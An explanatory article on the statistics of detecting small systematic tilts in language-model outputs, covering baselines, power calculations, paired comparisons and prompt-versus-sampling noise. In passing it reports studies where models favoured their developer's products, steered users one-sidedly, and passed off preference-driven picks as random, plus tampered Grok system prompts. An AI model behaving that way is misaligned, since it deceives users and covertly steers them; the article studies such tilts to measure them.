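# How large an evaluation must be to detect a small systematic tilt in a language model's outputs

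## What a small tilt is, and what it means to detect one

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, writes an answer by drawing one fragment of text after another at random, according to a set of probabilities. It can therefore give different answers to the same question. When a question has no single right answer, such as which laptop to buy or whether a city should cap rents, the share of answers that favor each option, or none, describes the model's position better than any single answer does.

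A tilt is a systematic shift in how often a model's answers favour one side, option or value, measured against a stated reference point. A small tilt is a shift of a few percentage points, such as from 50% to 52%. Suppose two products are equally good and a model recommends one of them 52% of the time. An even-handed model could also have given any one of those answers, so detecting the tilt requires counting how often the model recommends each product.

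Calling a shift a "tilt" doesn't imply that it is unfair. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" in the same descriptive sense, for a systematic shift in decisions that may or may not be unfair. In one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged pairs of loan applications with identical finances but a different sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 inputs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. The tilts the paper lists in hiring decisions by seven models range from 2.7 to 5.1 points. That list includes only tilts that passed a significance test and that the models mostly left out of their stated reasoning, so it provides little evidence of how common smaller tilts are.

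A few points matter because so many people ask. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the company's audience as 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that 1% of them, 12 million people, each ask one question a week on which the model has a two-point tilt. The tilt then changes about 240,000 answers every week. Someone who asks one such question a week would meet roughly one changed answer a year, with no way of telling which one it was. (These are changed answers, not changed minds. How far an answer moves its reader is a separate question, and it takes experiments with people to settle it.)

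### From answers to a number

Before anyone can count, each answer has to become a number, and the way to do that depends on what the model is favouring.

The hardest lean to score is a persuasive one, in which a model helping someone think through a contested question makes one side look better. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 such questions to six models. They first made each model choose a side six times per question to establish its own position. Then, in fresh conversations, they posed as a user who leaned one way or the other and wanted help with the question. Two AI judges (language models that score other models' answers and make errors of their own) rated each reply from −4, strongly for one side, to +4, strongly for the other. The researchers flipped signs where necessary so that a positive score always meant the model's own side, then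 compared the replies given to users with opposite leanings.

Suppose the model scores +3 when the user shares its position and −1 when the user does not. The average, +1, measures how far the model leans toward its own position. Half the difference, 2, measures how far it goes along with the user. When asked simply to argue a given side, all six models argued either side at nearly full strength, with an average close to zero. But when users asked for help thinking the question through, the replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time if the user leaned against the model's side and 16% of the time if the user leaned with it. A model can therefore pass one test of even-handedness and show a lean on another that uses the same questions.

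A recommendation preference is easier to count, because the answer names something. The usual measure is the share of answers that favour A. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models, asked to recommend an AI assistant, name Claude in 92% of their answers. This share depends heavily on the question. Across the product categories in that paper, a model's most-named brand accounts for 89% of its answers when the model is asked to name a brand, but only 31% when it is asked to pick one. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) uses a looser measure, the share of responses whose first five recommendations include the favoured brand or other entity. This works for lists, but it stays the same when a favourite moves from fifth place to first.

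For a value judgement, the cleanest measure is a share of forced choices. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate leisure activities and, separately, to choose at random between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. If the picks were random, each activity would win half of the time. The GPT and Gemini models, and some of the Claude models, more often picked the activity they rated higher, even when they had a clock to use as a source of randomness. The models mostly presented their picks as random.

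These numbers do not convert neatly into one another. If every answer scored either −4 or +4 on the −4 to +4 scale, a 52–48 split would give a mean of +0.16. The mean would be the same if every answer leaned by a barely visible 0.16, but a plain count of answers for and against could easily miss that lean.

### Compared with what

A share of 52% is a tilt only relative to some baseline, and the choice of baseline determines which question the evaluation answers.

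An evaluator can build the balance into the test. One way is to write pairs of prompts that are identical except for a feature that should make no difference. Betley and colleagues had a user ask how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop and mention a possible investment, in Anthropic in one version and in its competitor OpenAI in the other. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. Another way is to randomly assign the feature, such as a brand name, to one of two options. A model that is indifferent to the name will then choose the option with that name half the time on average, whatever the merits of the options. Both designs show whether a model treats A and B differently when nothing relevant separates them, without requiring an outside opinion about the right answer.

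A questionnaire's midpoint is neutral only if its items are balanced. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), the Political Compass Test, the instrument that auditors of political slant use most, does not have directionally balanced items. Even with balanced items, a null result is ambiguous. As Betley and colleagues point out, a model that shows no difference between mirrored prompts may be keeping its values out of its answers, or it may have no preference between those particular outcomes. Many everyday questions can't be designed to be balanced. Two real laptops, for example, are not equally good, so we can't assume that an honest adviser would recommend each of them half of the time.

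Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself avoids that difficulty, because it requires no view about what the right share would be. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) set this up as a test between two hypotheses, that the model behind a service is unchanged and that it has changed, and aim to keep both false alarms and missed changes low at little cost. This comparison can't detect a tilt that was already present in the earlier version. Many changes also have nothing to do with favouring anyone. For example, the provider may have compressed the model to save money or moved it to different hardware. To find a tilt, the evaluator has to show that the answers moved in a particular direction, not just that they changed.

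Other models or public opinion can serve as an outside standard. The 92% for Claude is informative because *How Language Models Learn Taste* also reports that other companies' models name Claude in 15% of their answers. Such a comparison shows whether a model is unusual, but not whether the standard is fair. Models often agree with one another. When the task is simply to name a brand, the most common brand in a category takes 76% of answers across the models in that paper. Comparing models would not reveal a tilt that they all share. Public opinion can be a flawed standard too, because a majority can be wrong about a fact, and someone has to decide whose opinion counts.

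A model's tilt depends on what it is compared with. A model that favours A in 52% of its answers has a two-point tilt towards A relative to an even split, no tilt relative to a predecessor that also favoured A in 52%, and a three-point tilt towards B relative to competitors that average 55%. A reported tilt therefore means very little without a stated reference point.

### Tilt and intention

Covert steering is a tilt that someone has deliberately put into a model or product without disclosing it. Pradhan and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any reply that makes one side look better without disclosing a view, whether or not anyone meant the model to do so. The narrower sense is close to what *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) calls hidden intentions, which include recommending affiliated products in apparently neutral advice and framing political topics selectively.

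Statistics can establish a tilt but not the intention that covert steering requires. The 92% for Claude would look the same whether Anthropic had trained its models to promote the product, the preference was a side effect of teaching a model its own name, or it came from the text the models learned from. Collecting more answers would make the percentage more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Evidence of intention has to come from other sources, such as instructions, internal records or the people involved.

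It did so in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents that year in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives along with a user's question) of Grok on the social network X. In February users noticed an instruction to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, which they could read because xAI makes the prompt public. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that, according to xAI, an employee had made the change without asking for confirmation, and the company reversed it once people pointed it out.

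In May, Grok's replies included theories about "white genocide". xAI blamed an unauthorised modification by someone who had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). In July, the chatbot began calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced the behaviour to a new instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI itself said that an update had mistakenly brought in outdated instructions and had been live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

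Of the three, the May change comes closest to covert steering. The February instruction was deliberate but was in a public prompt, and the July one was an accident, if xAI is right. Nobody needed a statistical test to see that something was wrong in any of these cases, because individual replies in May and July were grotesque and anyone could read the February instruction.

Smaller shifts are harder to detect. Shortly before the July posts became a scandal, users accused Grok of a renewed rightward tilt after xAI told it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). They may well have been right, but a few striking answers cannot show how far the average answer moved. Users can also miss problems. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's responses worse and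 went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

### What 520 answers out of 1,000 can show

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 1,000 unrelated questions, designed so that an even-handed model would favour A half the time, and 520 answers favour A. That is two percentage points above half, but an even-handed model could produce the same result by chance.

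A fair coin tossed 1,000 times rarely lands on heads exactly 500 times, and an even-handed model's answers vary in the same way. The standard error measures this sampling variation. It is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited sampling would give, and for 1,000 answers that split about evenly it is 1.6 percentage points. The observed 52% is about 1.3 standard errors from 50%, and an even-handed model would give a result at least that far from 50%, in either direction, more than one time in five. The usual 95% interval runs from 48.9% to 55.1%, so the result is also compatible with a tilt much larger than two points.

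The evaluator sets a threshold in advance for reporting a tilt. Reporting a tilt where there is none is a false positive, and evaluators conventionally accept a 5% risk of one. With 1,000 answers, the count for A must therefore be at least 532 or at most 468, so a count of 520 is not enough to report a tilt.

Suppose the tilt is real and unlimited sampling would give exactly 52%. In a fresh set of 1,000 answers, the count would cross the threshold only about 23% of the time. This is the test's power, the probability that it detects a real tilt of a given size. The usual target is 80%. With 1,000 answers, an evaluation reaches that target only when the model's true share is around 54.5%, so its minimum detectable effect, the smallest tilt it detects with the chosen power, is about 4.5 points. Standard formulas give the number of answers needed to detect a smaller tilt. An evaluator who reports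 "no significant tilt" after 1,000 answers has good grounds to doubt a tilt of six or seven points, but has learned little about the two-point tilt that would alter 240,000 answers a week.

The comparison with a coin also assumes that the answers are independent. A thousand answers to ten nearly identical questions contain less information than a thousand answers to different questions.

The same problem arises in much larger tests when the difference is smaller. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) re-examined public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on shared sets of questions. Two of the models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two models were equally good, was 0.049 by one standard method and 0.054 by another, so only the first fell below the conventional threshold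 of 0.05. Kotawala calculates that detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions. The paper concludes that ten thousand questions are too few to separate the two models reliably, not that the models are equal.

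## How many answers the arithmetic requires

With 1,000 answers, an evaluation can reliably detect a tilt of about 4.5 percentage points. The number of answers required depends on the smallest tilt worth detecting, the acceptable risk of a false positive and the desired power. The calculations below use a 5% risk of a false positive and 80% power unless noted. They also assume that answers are independent, so an evaluation with groups of similar prompts would need more answers.

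### One model against a fixed 50%

Suppose each of *n* answers favours either A or B. If the two are equally likely, a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging *n* answers divides this by √*n*, so the standard error of the share favouring A is 0.5/√*n*.

With a 5% risk of a false positive, the threshold for reporting a tilt is 1.96 standard errors from 50%, in either direction. With 2,401 answers, 1.96 standard errors equal two percentage points, so a true tilt of two points sits exactly on the threshold. Estimates scatter evenly around the true share, so half of all evaluations of this size would miss that tilt, which means the test has a power of only 50%.

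To reach 80% power, the true share has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The smallest detectable tilt, δ, is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

$$\delta = 2.80 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{2.80^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2}$$

The number of answers required is 19,600 divided by the square of the tilt in percentage points. A two-point tilt requires about 4,900 answers, and halving the tilt quadruples the number required.

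Answers that favour neither side don't count towards these totals, so if a fifth of the answers are neutral, the evaluator has to collect 25% more.

### Two models on separate prompts

The reference point is often another model, such as an earlier version or a competitor, whose share is also an estimate with sampling error. When the two models answer separate sets of prompts, the variances of the two estimates add, so the variance of the difference is 0.25/*n* + 0.25/*n*, twice that of a single estimate. Each model then has to give twice as many answers, so the total is four times as many as for comparing one model with a fixed 50%.

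| Tilt | One model against 50% | Two models, answers from each | Two models, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 785 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 3 points | 2,180 | 4,360 | 8,720 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 9,800 | 19,600 |
| 1 point | 19,600 | 39,200 | 78,400 |

Standard software gives nearly the same figures. The *pwr vignette*, a guide to a power-analysis package for the statistical language R, calculates 1,565 per group for 55% against 50%. (The small difference from 1,570 arises because answers vary slightly less at 55% than at 50%.)

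An evaluator with a large archive of answers from the reference model needs fewer answers from the new model, because the reference model's share is already known almost exactly. With 49,000 archived answers, about 5,450 from the new model are enough to detect a two-point difference.

The statistical conventions also affect how many answers are needed, though less than the size of the tilt does. Raising the power to 90% increases every figure in the table by about a third. Testing in one direction only, for example for a tilt towards the developer's own products, reduces every figure by about a fifth. In UCLA OARC's *two independent proportions power analysis*, a drug trial meant to detect a fall from 30% to 15% needs 121 patients per group with a two-sided test and 95 with a one-sided test. A one-sided test requires the evaluator to choose the direction before seeing any answers, and it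 cannot detect a tilt the other way. Testing many subjects at once, or checking the results repeatedly as they come in, requires a stricter significance threshold and therefore more answers.

Power calculators often let users choose a "small", "medium" or "large" effect instead of entering percentages, but the "small" setting is much too large for small tilts. According to the *pwr vignette*, detecting a "small" difference between two proportions takes 393 people per group. Starting from 50%, that difference is about ten points. An evaluator who used this setting to look for a two-point tilt would collect a twenty-fifth of the answers needed.

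### Putting the same prompts to both models

A paired comparison, in which both models answer the same prompts, usually needs fewer answers. Score each answer 1 if it favours A and 0 if it doesn't, and subtract one model's score from the other's on every prompt. The average of these differences is the gap between the models. Its precision depends on the variance of the differences:

$$\sigma_D^2 = p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) - 2\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

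Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' shares and ρ is the correlation between their scores across prompts. The first two terms are the variances that a comparison on separate prompts would have to bear in full. The last term is the saving. If some prompts draw both models towards A and others draw both towards B, that variation cancels out in the subtraction. The number of prompts is then

$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times \sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

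*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a more general version of this formula, with extra terms for cases where a model answers each question several times.

Kotawala gives an example with shares of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30. The two separate variances are 0.2275 and 0.2400, and subtracting 0.1402 for the correlation from their sum leaves 0.3273. Multiplying by 2.80² and dividing by 0.05² gives 1,028 prompts. If the models answered separate prompts, each would need about 1,470, so pairing reduces the number of prompts per model by 30%.

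The number of prompts saved depends on how often the models disagree. A prompt on which both models favour A, or neither does, contributes nothing to the gap. For scores of 0 and 1, the variance of the differences is the share of prompts on which the models disagree, minus the square of the gap. In Kotawala's example they disagree on 33% of prompts. If they disagreed on only 10%, as two versions of the same model might, detecting a two-point shift would take about 1,950 prompts instead of 9,800 per model, and with 2.5% disagreement it would take fewer than 500.

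Kotawala compared five open models on four benchmarks, for a total of 40 comparisons. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. (The paper attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but the sample-size formula Miller derives is paired.) On a larger test of 12,032 questions, one pair of models differed by 1.73 points and had a correlation of 0.93. Detecting that gap takes 778 questions, compared with 5,787 for another pair that differed by 1.88 points but had a correlation of 0.45.

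The paired formula also worked when Kotawala tested it on three of the 40 comparisons. Random samples of the prescribed number of questions detected the gap 80% to 83% of the time. But those gaps were between 6 and 10 points, so this is little evidence of how the formula performs on very small ones.

Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions for the size of the gap. These were all seven with gaps of two points or less and four of the ten with gaps between two and five points. Every comparison with a gap above five points had enough questions.

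Pairing will probably reduce the number of answers needed by less for tilts than for benchmark scores. Models tend to find the same benchmark questions hard, so their scores are correlated. But suppose a model recommends each of two laptops half of the time on every prompt. An identical copy, answering independently, would agree with it on only half of the prompts, so the correlation would be zero and pairing would not help. Pairing helps only to the extent that some prompts lead to one laptop more often than others do, so an evaluator should measure the correlation in a pilot instead of taking it from a leaderboard.

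Pairing also requires each model's answers to the individual questions. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-examined nine models' scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Chandrahas had only the published totals and therefore had to treat the models as if they had answered separate questions. After a correction for the 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant. A paired analysis might well have separated some of those models.

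#### A mistake that halves the number

An evaluator can take the sample size for separate prompts from a calculator and multiply it by one minus the correlation, but only if the calculator allows for chance variation in both models' shares. In Kotawala's example, such a calculator gives 1,471 answers per model, and 70% of that is 1,030. A calculator that allows for variation in just one share, which is right for comparing one model against a fixed standard, gives 736. Taking 70% of that gives only 515 prompts, and the test's power is then about 51%, not 80%.

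Kotawala reports that the formula in Cohen's 1988 textbook on power analysis, the free program G\*Power, and R's pwr package all give the lower figure. Worked examples for the two programs contradict this. The *pwr vignette* gives 1,565 per group for 55% against 50%, which allows for variation in both groups; the halved figure would be about 780. UCLA OARC gets its 121 patients per group from G\*Power, where halving would give about 60. Users can still get the halved figure, but probably by choosing a one-sample formula for a two-sample problem, not by using these programs' two-sample functions. A user can check any calculator by entering 55% and 50%. If it returns about 1,565, the figure is right for two models on separate prompts.

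### Why the starting share matters

The main table applies to shares near 50%. Answers vary less when the share is closer to 0% or 100%, so the same gap in percentage points is easier to detect. The *pwr vignette* gives 424 observations per group for distinguishing 10% from 5%, compared with 1,565 for distinguishing 55% from 50%.

Despite this apparent advantage, lopsided questions are usually a worse place to search for a tilt, because the same push moves a lopsided choice by far fewer percentage points. A push is most naturally measured in log-odds. The odds of A are the share of answers for A divided by the share against, so they are 1 at 50% and 19 at 95%. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A language model gives each possible next fragment of text a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding a fixed amount to one option's score raises its log-odds by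 the same amount, whatever its initial probability.

A push that moves a model from 50% to 52% adds 0.08 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 1.083. At 95%, the same push raises the share only to 95.4%, as the odds go from 19 to about 20.6. The table shows the effect at shares in between, along with the number of answers needed from each of two models on separate prompts to detect it.

| Share before the push | Share after | Change in points | Answers from each model |
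|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.00% | 2.00 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 81.25% | 1.25 | 15,700 |
| 90% | 90.70% | 0.70 | 28,100 |
| 95% | 95.37% | 0.37 | 53,500 |

These figures are a rough guide, because an instruction or a round of training won't shift every question by exactly the same amount. Still, they suggest that a weak push is easiest to detect with questions on which the model is close to undecided. When Anthropic's models already name Claude in 92% of their recommendations of an AI assistant, a further push can raise that share only slightly.

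Mixing in lopsided questions can increase the number of answers needed. If half of the prompts start at 50% and half at 95%, and the evaluator pools all the answers, the average shift falls to about 1.2 points, and detecting it takes about 22,000 answers from each model. Half of those, 11,000, go to the 50% questions, which is more than the 9,800 that would have been enough without the lopsided ones.

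An evaluation built from close calls measures the tilt only on close calls. If most of what users ask has a clear favourite, a two-point tilt on the undecided questions overstates the share of everyday answers that the push changes.

### What a null result permits

The conclusion an evaluator can draw from a non-significant result depends on which tilts the data exclude, but *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* reports that researchers routinely summarise such results as "no difference".

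A confidence interval is the simplest way to show this. With 1,000 answers, the 95% interval is about six points wide, too wide to exclude two-point tilts in both directions (48% and 52%). If 50.3% of 4,900 answers favour A, the interval runs from 48.9% to 51.7% and excludes both. That result does not differ significantly from 50%, but it is good evidence that any tilt is below two points.

An equivalence test can support a formal claim that any tilt is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. The evaluator first sets a margin, the smallest tilt that would matter, say two points. The evaluator then tests whether the data rule out a tilt that large or larger towards A, and does the same for B. If both tilts are ruled out at the 5% level, the evaluator can state that the model is within two points of even. This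 is equivalent to the 90% confidence interval lying entirely between 48% and 52%.

An evaluator needs about 5,350 answers to show that a model with no tilt lies within two points, slightly more than to detect a two-point tilt. Each one-sided test has a threshold of 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96, which reduces the number of answers needed, but the estimate can now miss on either side by chance. For an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator can allow a 10% risk of missing on each side, which requires 1.28 standard errors instead of 0.84. The margin must therefore equal 1.645 + 1.28, or about 2.93, standard errors. *Adapting power calculations to include a superiority margin* combines 1.28 with a stricter threshold of 1.96 in a calculation for comparing two blood glucose analysers. With that threshold, the two-point test needs about 6,570 answers.

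The figure of 5,350 answers applies only if the true tilt is zero. If the model has a one-point tilt, which the evaluator has decided is harmless, the true tilt is only one point below the two-point margin, and it takes about 15,500 answers to show that it is below the margin. Evaluators who expect a small but tolerable tilt should plan for the larger number.

A looser margin makes the test much easier to pass. With a margin of five points, about 860 answers are enough for a model without a tilt. A claim that a model is "equivalent to neutral" therefore means little without the margin, and the evaluator has to fix the margin before seeing the results. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a reanalysis of studies that included AI advice to jurors, shows how the result can depend on the margin. Two of its tests for an effect of the authority's source were not significant.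 With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, one result passed the equivalence test (p = 0.003) and the other narrowly failed (p = 0.051), leaving it inconclusive. With a margin of 0.10, neither passed. For a choice that splits evenly, 0.20 standard deviations is ten points, so even passing at that margin would not rule out a small tilt.

A large evaluation can also detect a tilt and show that it is small. If 50.7% of 50,000 answers favour A, the result is clearly statistically significant, and the 90% interval, from 50.3% to 51.1%, is well inside a two-point margin.

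### Why small studies exaggerate the tilts they find

An evaluation that is too small usually misses a real tilt, and when it does detect one, the estimated size is usually too large.

In the earlier example, a model with a true two-point tilt gives 1,000 answers. The threshold for significance is 532 answers for A, so every significant estimate is at least 3.2 points and overstates the tilt. These estimates average about 4.1 points, roughly twice the true tilt. With 4,900 answers, the threshold is 1.4 points, below the true tilt, and the average significant estimate is only about 2.3 points.

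With very small samples, even the direction of the measured tilt becomes unreliable. With 200 answers, the same evaluation reaches significance only about 7% of the time. When it does, the measured tilt is nearly nine points on average and is in the wrong direction about 6% of the time.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem to the attention of language technology evaluators. In its worked example, a new model is two percentage points more accurate than an old one, and the two agree on 90% of questions. With 500 questions, the power is about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80%, and the factor is 1.1.

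They also surveyed the benchmarks of the time. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can recognise positive and negative sentences, a gain over the best model had to be about one point to be detected reliably, but papers that claimed a new record reported an average gain of 0.57 points. The models and benchmarks in that survey are now outdated, but Basile, Sarvazyan and González (2026), in *How Many Samples Do We Need?*, still find that many evaluations are underpowered and that claims of improvement are overstated as a result.

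The exaggeration comes from selecting results by their significance, so it affects any collection of published tilts that lacks null results. The list of hiring tilts described earlier lacks them, so some of its figures are probably overestimates, by an amount that depends on each test's power.

An exaggerated estimate also makes follow-up studies too small. Suppose an evaluator finds a significant tilt of 4.1 points with 1,000 answers. By the formula, confirming a tilt of that size requires about 1,170 new answers. If the true tilt is two points, a follow-up with 1,170 answers has a power of about 28%, so it will probably miss the tilt, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the first finding was a fluke. It is safer to plan the second study around the smallest tilt that would matter. If that is two points, the study needs 4,900 new answers, whatever the first study found.

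## How many prompts, wordings and repeated answers to use

Detecting a two-point tilt against an even split takes about 4,900 independent answers. An evaluator could ask 4,900 different questions once each, or 49 questions 100 times each, at about the same cost. But 49 questions are a poor guide to how the model answers everything else users ask, however precisely the evaluator measures each one.

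### Which questions the result is about

An evaluation is a kind of survey, with prompts in place of people. A pollster first decides which population to study, such as all registered voters in France. An evaluator also has to choose a population, such as all the questions about laptops that Americans ask a chatbot in a year, and then draw prompts from it at random. Companies that run chatbots can draw them from their logs. Outside evaluators mostly can't, so they write prompts themselves or have a language model write them. Their results then apply to questions like those prompts, and no calculation can show how closely the prompts resemble what users ask.

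Some evaluations concern only the questions asked, not a wider population of questions. A regulator, for example, might want to know how a model answers 50 particular questions about an upcoming referendum. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two cases in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The same distinction applies to tilts. An estimate for the population has a wider margin of error, because another draw of questions would have given a different result. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population, according to *New Report*, NIST's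 summary of the publication.

The mix of prompts often differs from the mix of user questions. Suppose 80% of users' relevant questions are about products and 20% are about politics, but the evaluator writes 1,000 prompts of each kind to measure both well. If the model has a one-point tilt on products and a six-point tilt on politics, the plain average is 3.5 points, but the average over users' questions is only 2.0. Weighting each group by its share of users' questions corrects this.

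The correction reduces precision somewhat. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook on household surveys, work through the same 80/20 split for a country with two regions. The weights multiply the variance by 1.36, so 2,000 interviews give the same precision as 1,471 in a sample that matches the population. For the evaluator with 2,000 prompts, the minimum detectable effect rises from 3.1 to about 3.7 points. If answers vary about equally in each group, the general factor is one plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean). It reaches 5.5 when two groups each make up half of the population and one has 20 times the other's sampling rate.

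An evaluator who only needs the overall figure can avoid this loss by drawing prompts from each group in proportion to its share. According to Kalton and colleagues, such a sample is at least as precise as a simple random one if the groups are large, and it is more precise when the groups differ. Weights can't make up for a kind of question that is missing from the set.

### Sampling noise and prompt noise

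Two kinds of variation contribute to the error in an estimated share. Sampling noise is variation between a model's answers to the same prompt. Prompt noise comes from having drawn one set of prompts and not another. With *N* unrelated prompts and *K* answers to each, the variance of the estimated share is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{sampling}}}{NK}$$

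Let *p*ᵢ be the share of answers to prompt *i* that would favour A with unlimited sampling. *V*<sub>prompt</sub> is the variance of *p*ᵢ across prompts, and *V*<sub>sampling</sub> is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). Because *K* appears only in the *V*<sub>sampling</sub> term, repeating prompts reduces sampling noise but not prompt noise, and reducing both requires more prompts.

If the overall share is near 50%, the two variances add up to about 0.25, which is the variance of a single answer in the earlier sample-size formulas. Those formulas therefore hold for one answer per prompt, regardless of how the variance is split between prompts and sampling, but the split matters once the evaluator repeats prompts.

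In Miller's example, *p*ᵢ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so *V*<sub>prompt</sub> is 1/12 and *V*<sub>sampling</sub> is 1/6. Collecting two answers per prompt instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and collecting four halves it, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. With these variances, the smallest detectable tilt is about 12 points for 49 prompts with 100 answers each, compared with two points for 4,900 prompts with one answer each.

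Doubling the number of prompts would have required the same number of answers as asking every prompt twice, and it would have halved the variance. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the general rule for an estimate with this kind of variance. For a fixed total of answers, one answer per prompt is best, as long as there are enough independent prompts and they cost nothing extra.

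The rule changes if the claim is about a fixed set of questions. If the evaluator asks every question in the set, there is no prompt noise, and repetition is the only way to gain precision. If the evaluator asks only some of the questions, the prompt term shrinks by the fraction of the set covered, according to the formula in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), so covering half of the set halves the term.

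#### Reducing sampling noise without more answers

If the answer is a single word and the provider reveals the model's probabilities for the next fragment of text, the evaluator can read *p*ᵢ directly. This removes sampling noise, which in Miller's example cuts the variance by two thirds compared with one answer per prompt. The method doesn't work for models that reason at length before they answer, because the probability of the final word then depends on the reasoning.

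Miller advises against lowering the temperature instead of repeating answers. Temperature controls the randomness in the model's choice of words. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so if it had chosen A 60% of the time on a prompt, it would now choose A every time. In the example above, this triples the variance between prompts, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is no smaller than with one ordinary answer per prompt.

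Setting the temperature to zero can also change the result. If *p*ᵢ is spread evenly between one third and 1, the average share is 67% at the normal setting but 75% at zero temperature. An evaluator would then report a share eight points higher than users encounter at the normal setting.

#### Different wordings

Asking a question in several wordings is usually better than repeating it in the same words. Each new wording also brings a new answer, so it averages out both the effect of the wording and some sampling noise. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied how to divide a fixed budget, using 200 questions from the MMLU knowledge test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. The best plan was to use all the available questions before adding wordings, and reallocating the budget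 this way roughly halved the error. A plan with one wording and one answer per question stopped improving once the questions ran out.

The wordings have to vary independently from question to question. If every prompt uses the same template, any effect the template has on all of them remains in the average, no matter how many questions there are.

### Why repetition helps more in a paired comparison

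Giving two models the same prompts cancels much of the prompt noise, leaving only the prompt-to-prompt variation in the gap between the models. Sampling noise doesn't cancel, because each model draws its answers independently, so the noise from both adds up. Sampling noise therefore makes up a larger share of the remaining noise, and repeating each prompt reduces that share.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures how much of the noise in test results comes from the choice of questions and how much from variation between a model's answers to the same question. Wang used question-by-question results from many tests to compare models in all possible pairs, more than 100,000 of them, and separated the two kinds of noise where there were several answers to each question. For MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, each model gave about 1,000 answers per question.

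Sampling noise was usually larger than prompt noise in these paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from prompt noise was typically less than half of that from sampling noise. Two training runs that started from the same model were even more alike, and their prompt noise on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, was about a sixth of their sampling noise. At that ratio, averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer.

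Wang gives an example using HumanEval, a small test of 164 programming problems. Suppose two models each solve about half of the problems. If they answer separate sets of problems once each, the gap between their scores must reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Giving both models the same problems (pairing) lowers this threshold to 8 points, and so does averaging many answers per problem on separate sets. Combining pairing and averaging lowers it to 2 to 4 points, because pairing mainly removes prompt noise and averaging removes sampling noise.

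These figures are the smallest observed gaps that would be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap (80% power), that gap has to be about 1.43 times as large, which is about 15 points for the simplest design and roughly 3 to 6 points for the best one.

Wang also found that in paired comparisons with one answer per question, the standard error of the gap between two models is, on many tests, about the same as the standard error of one model's score. A two-point gap near 50% would then take about 4,900 prompts per model instead of 9,800. Equal standard errors imply a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, which may be too high for tilts, since answers to close calls barely correlate.

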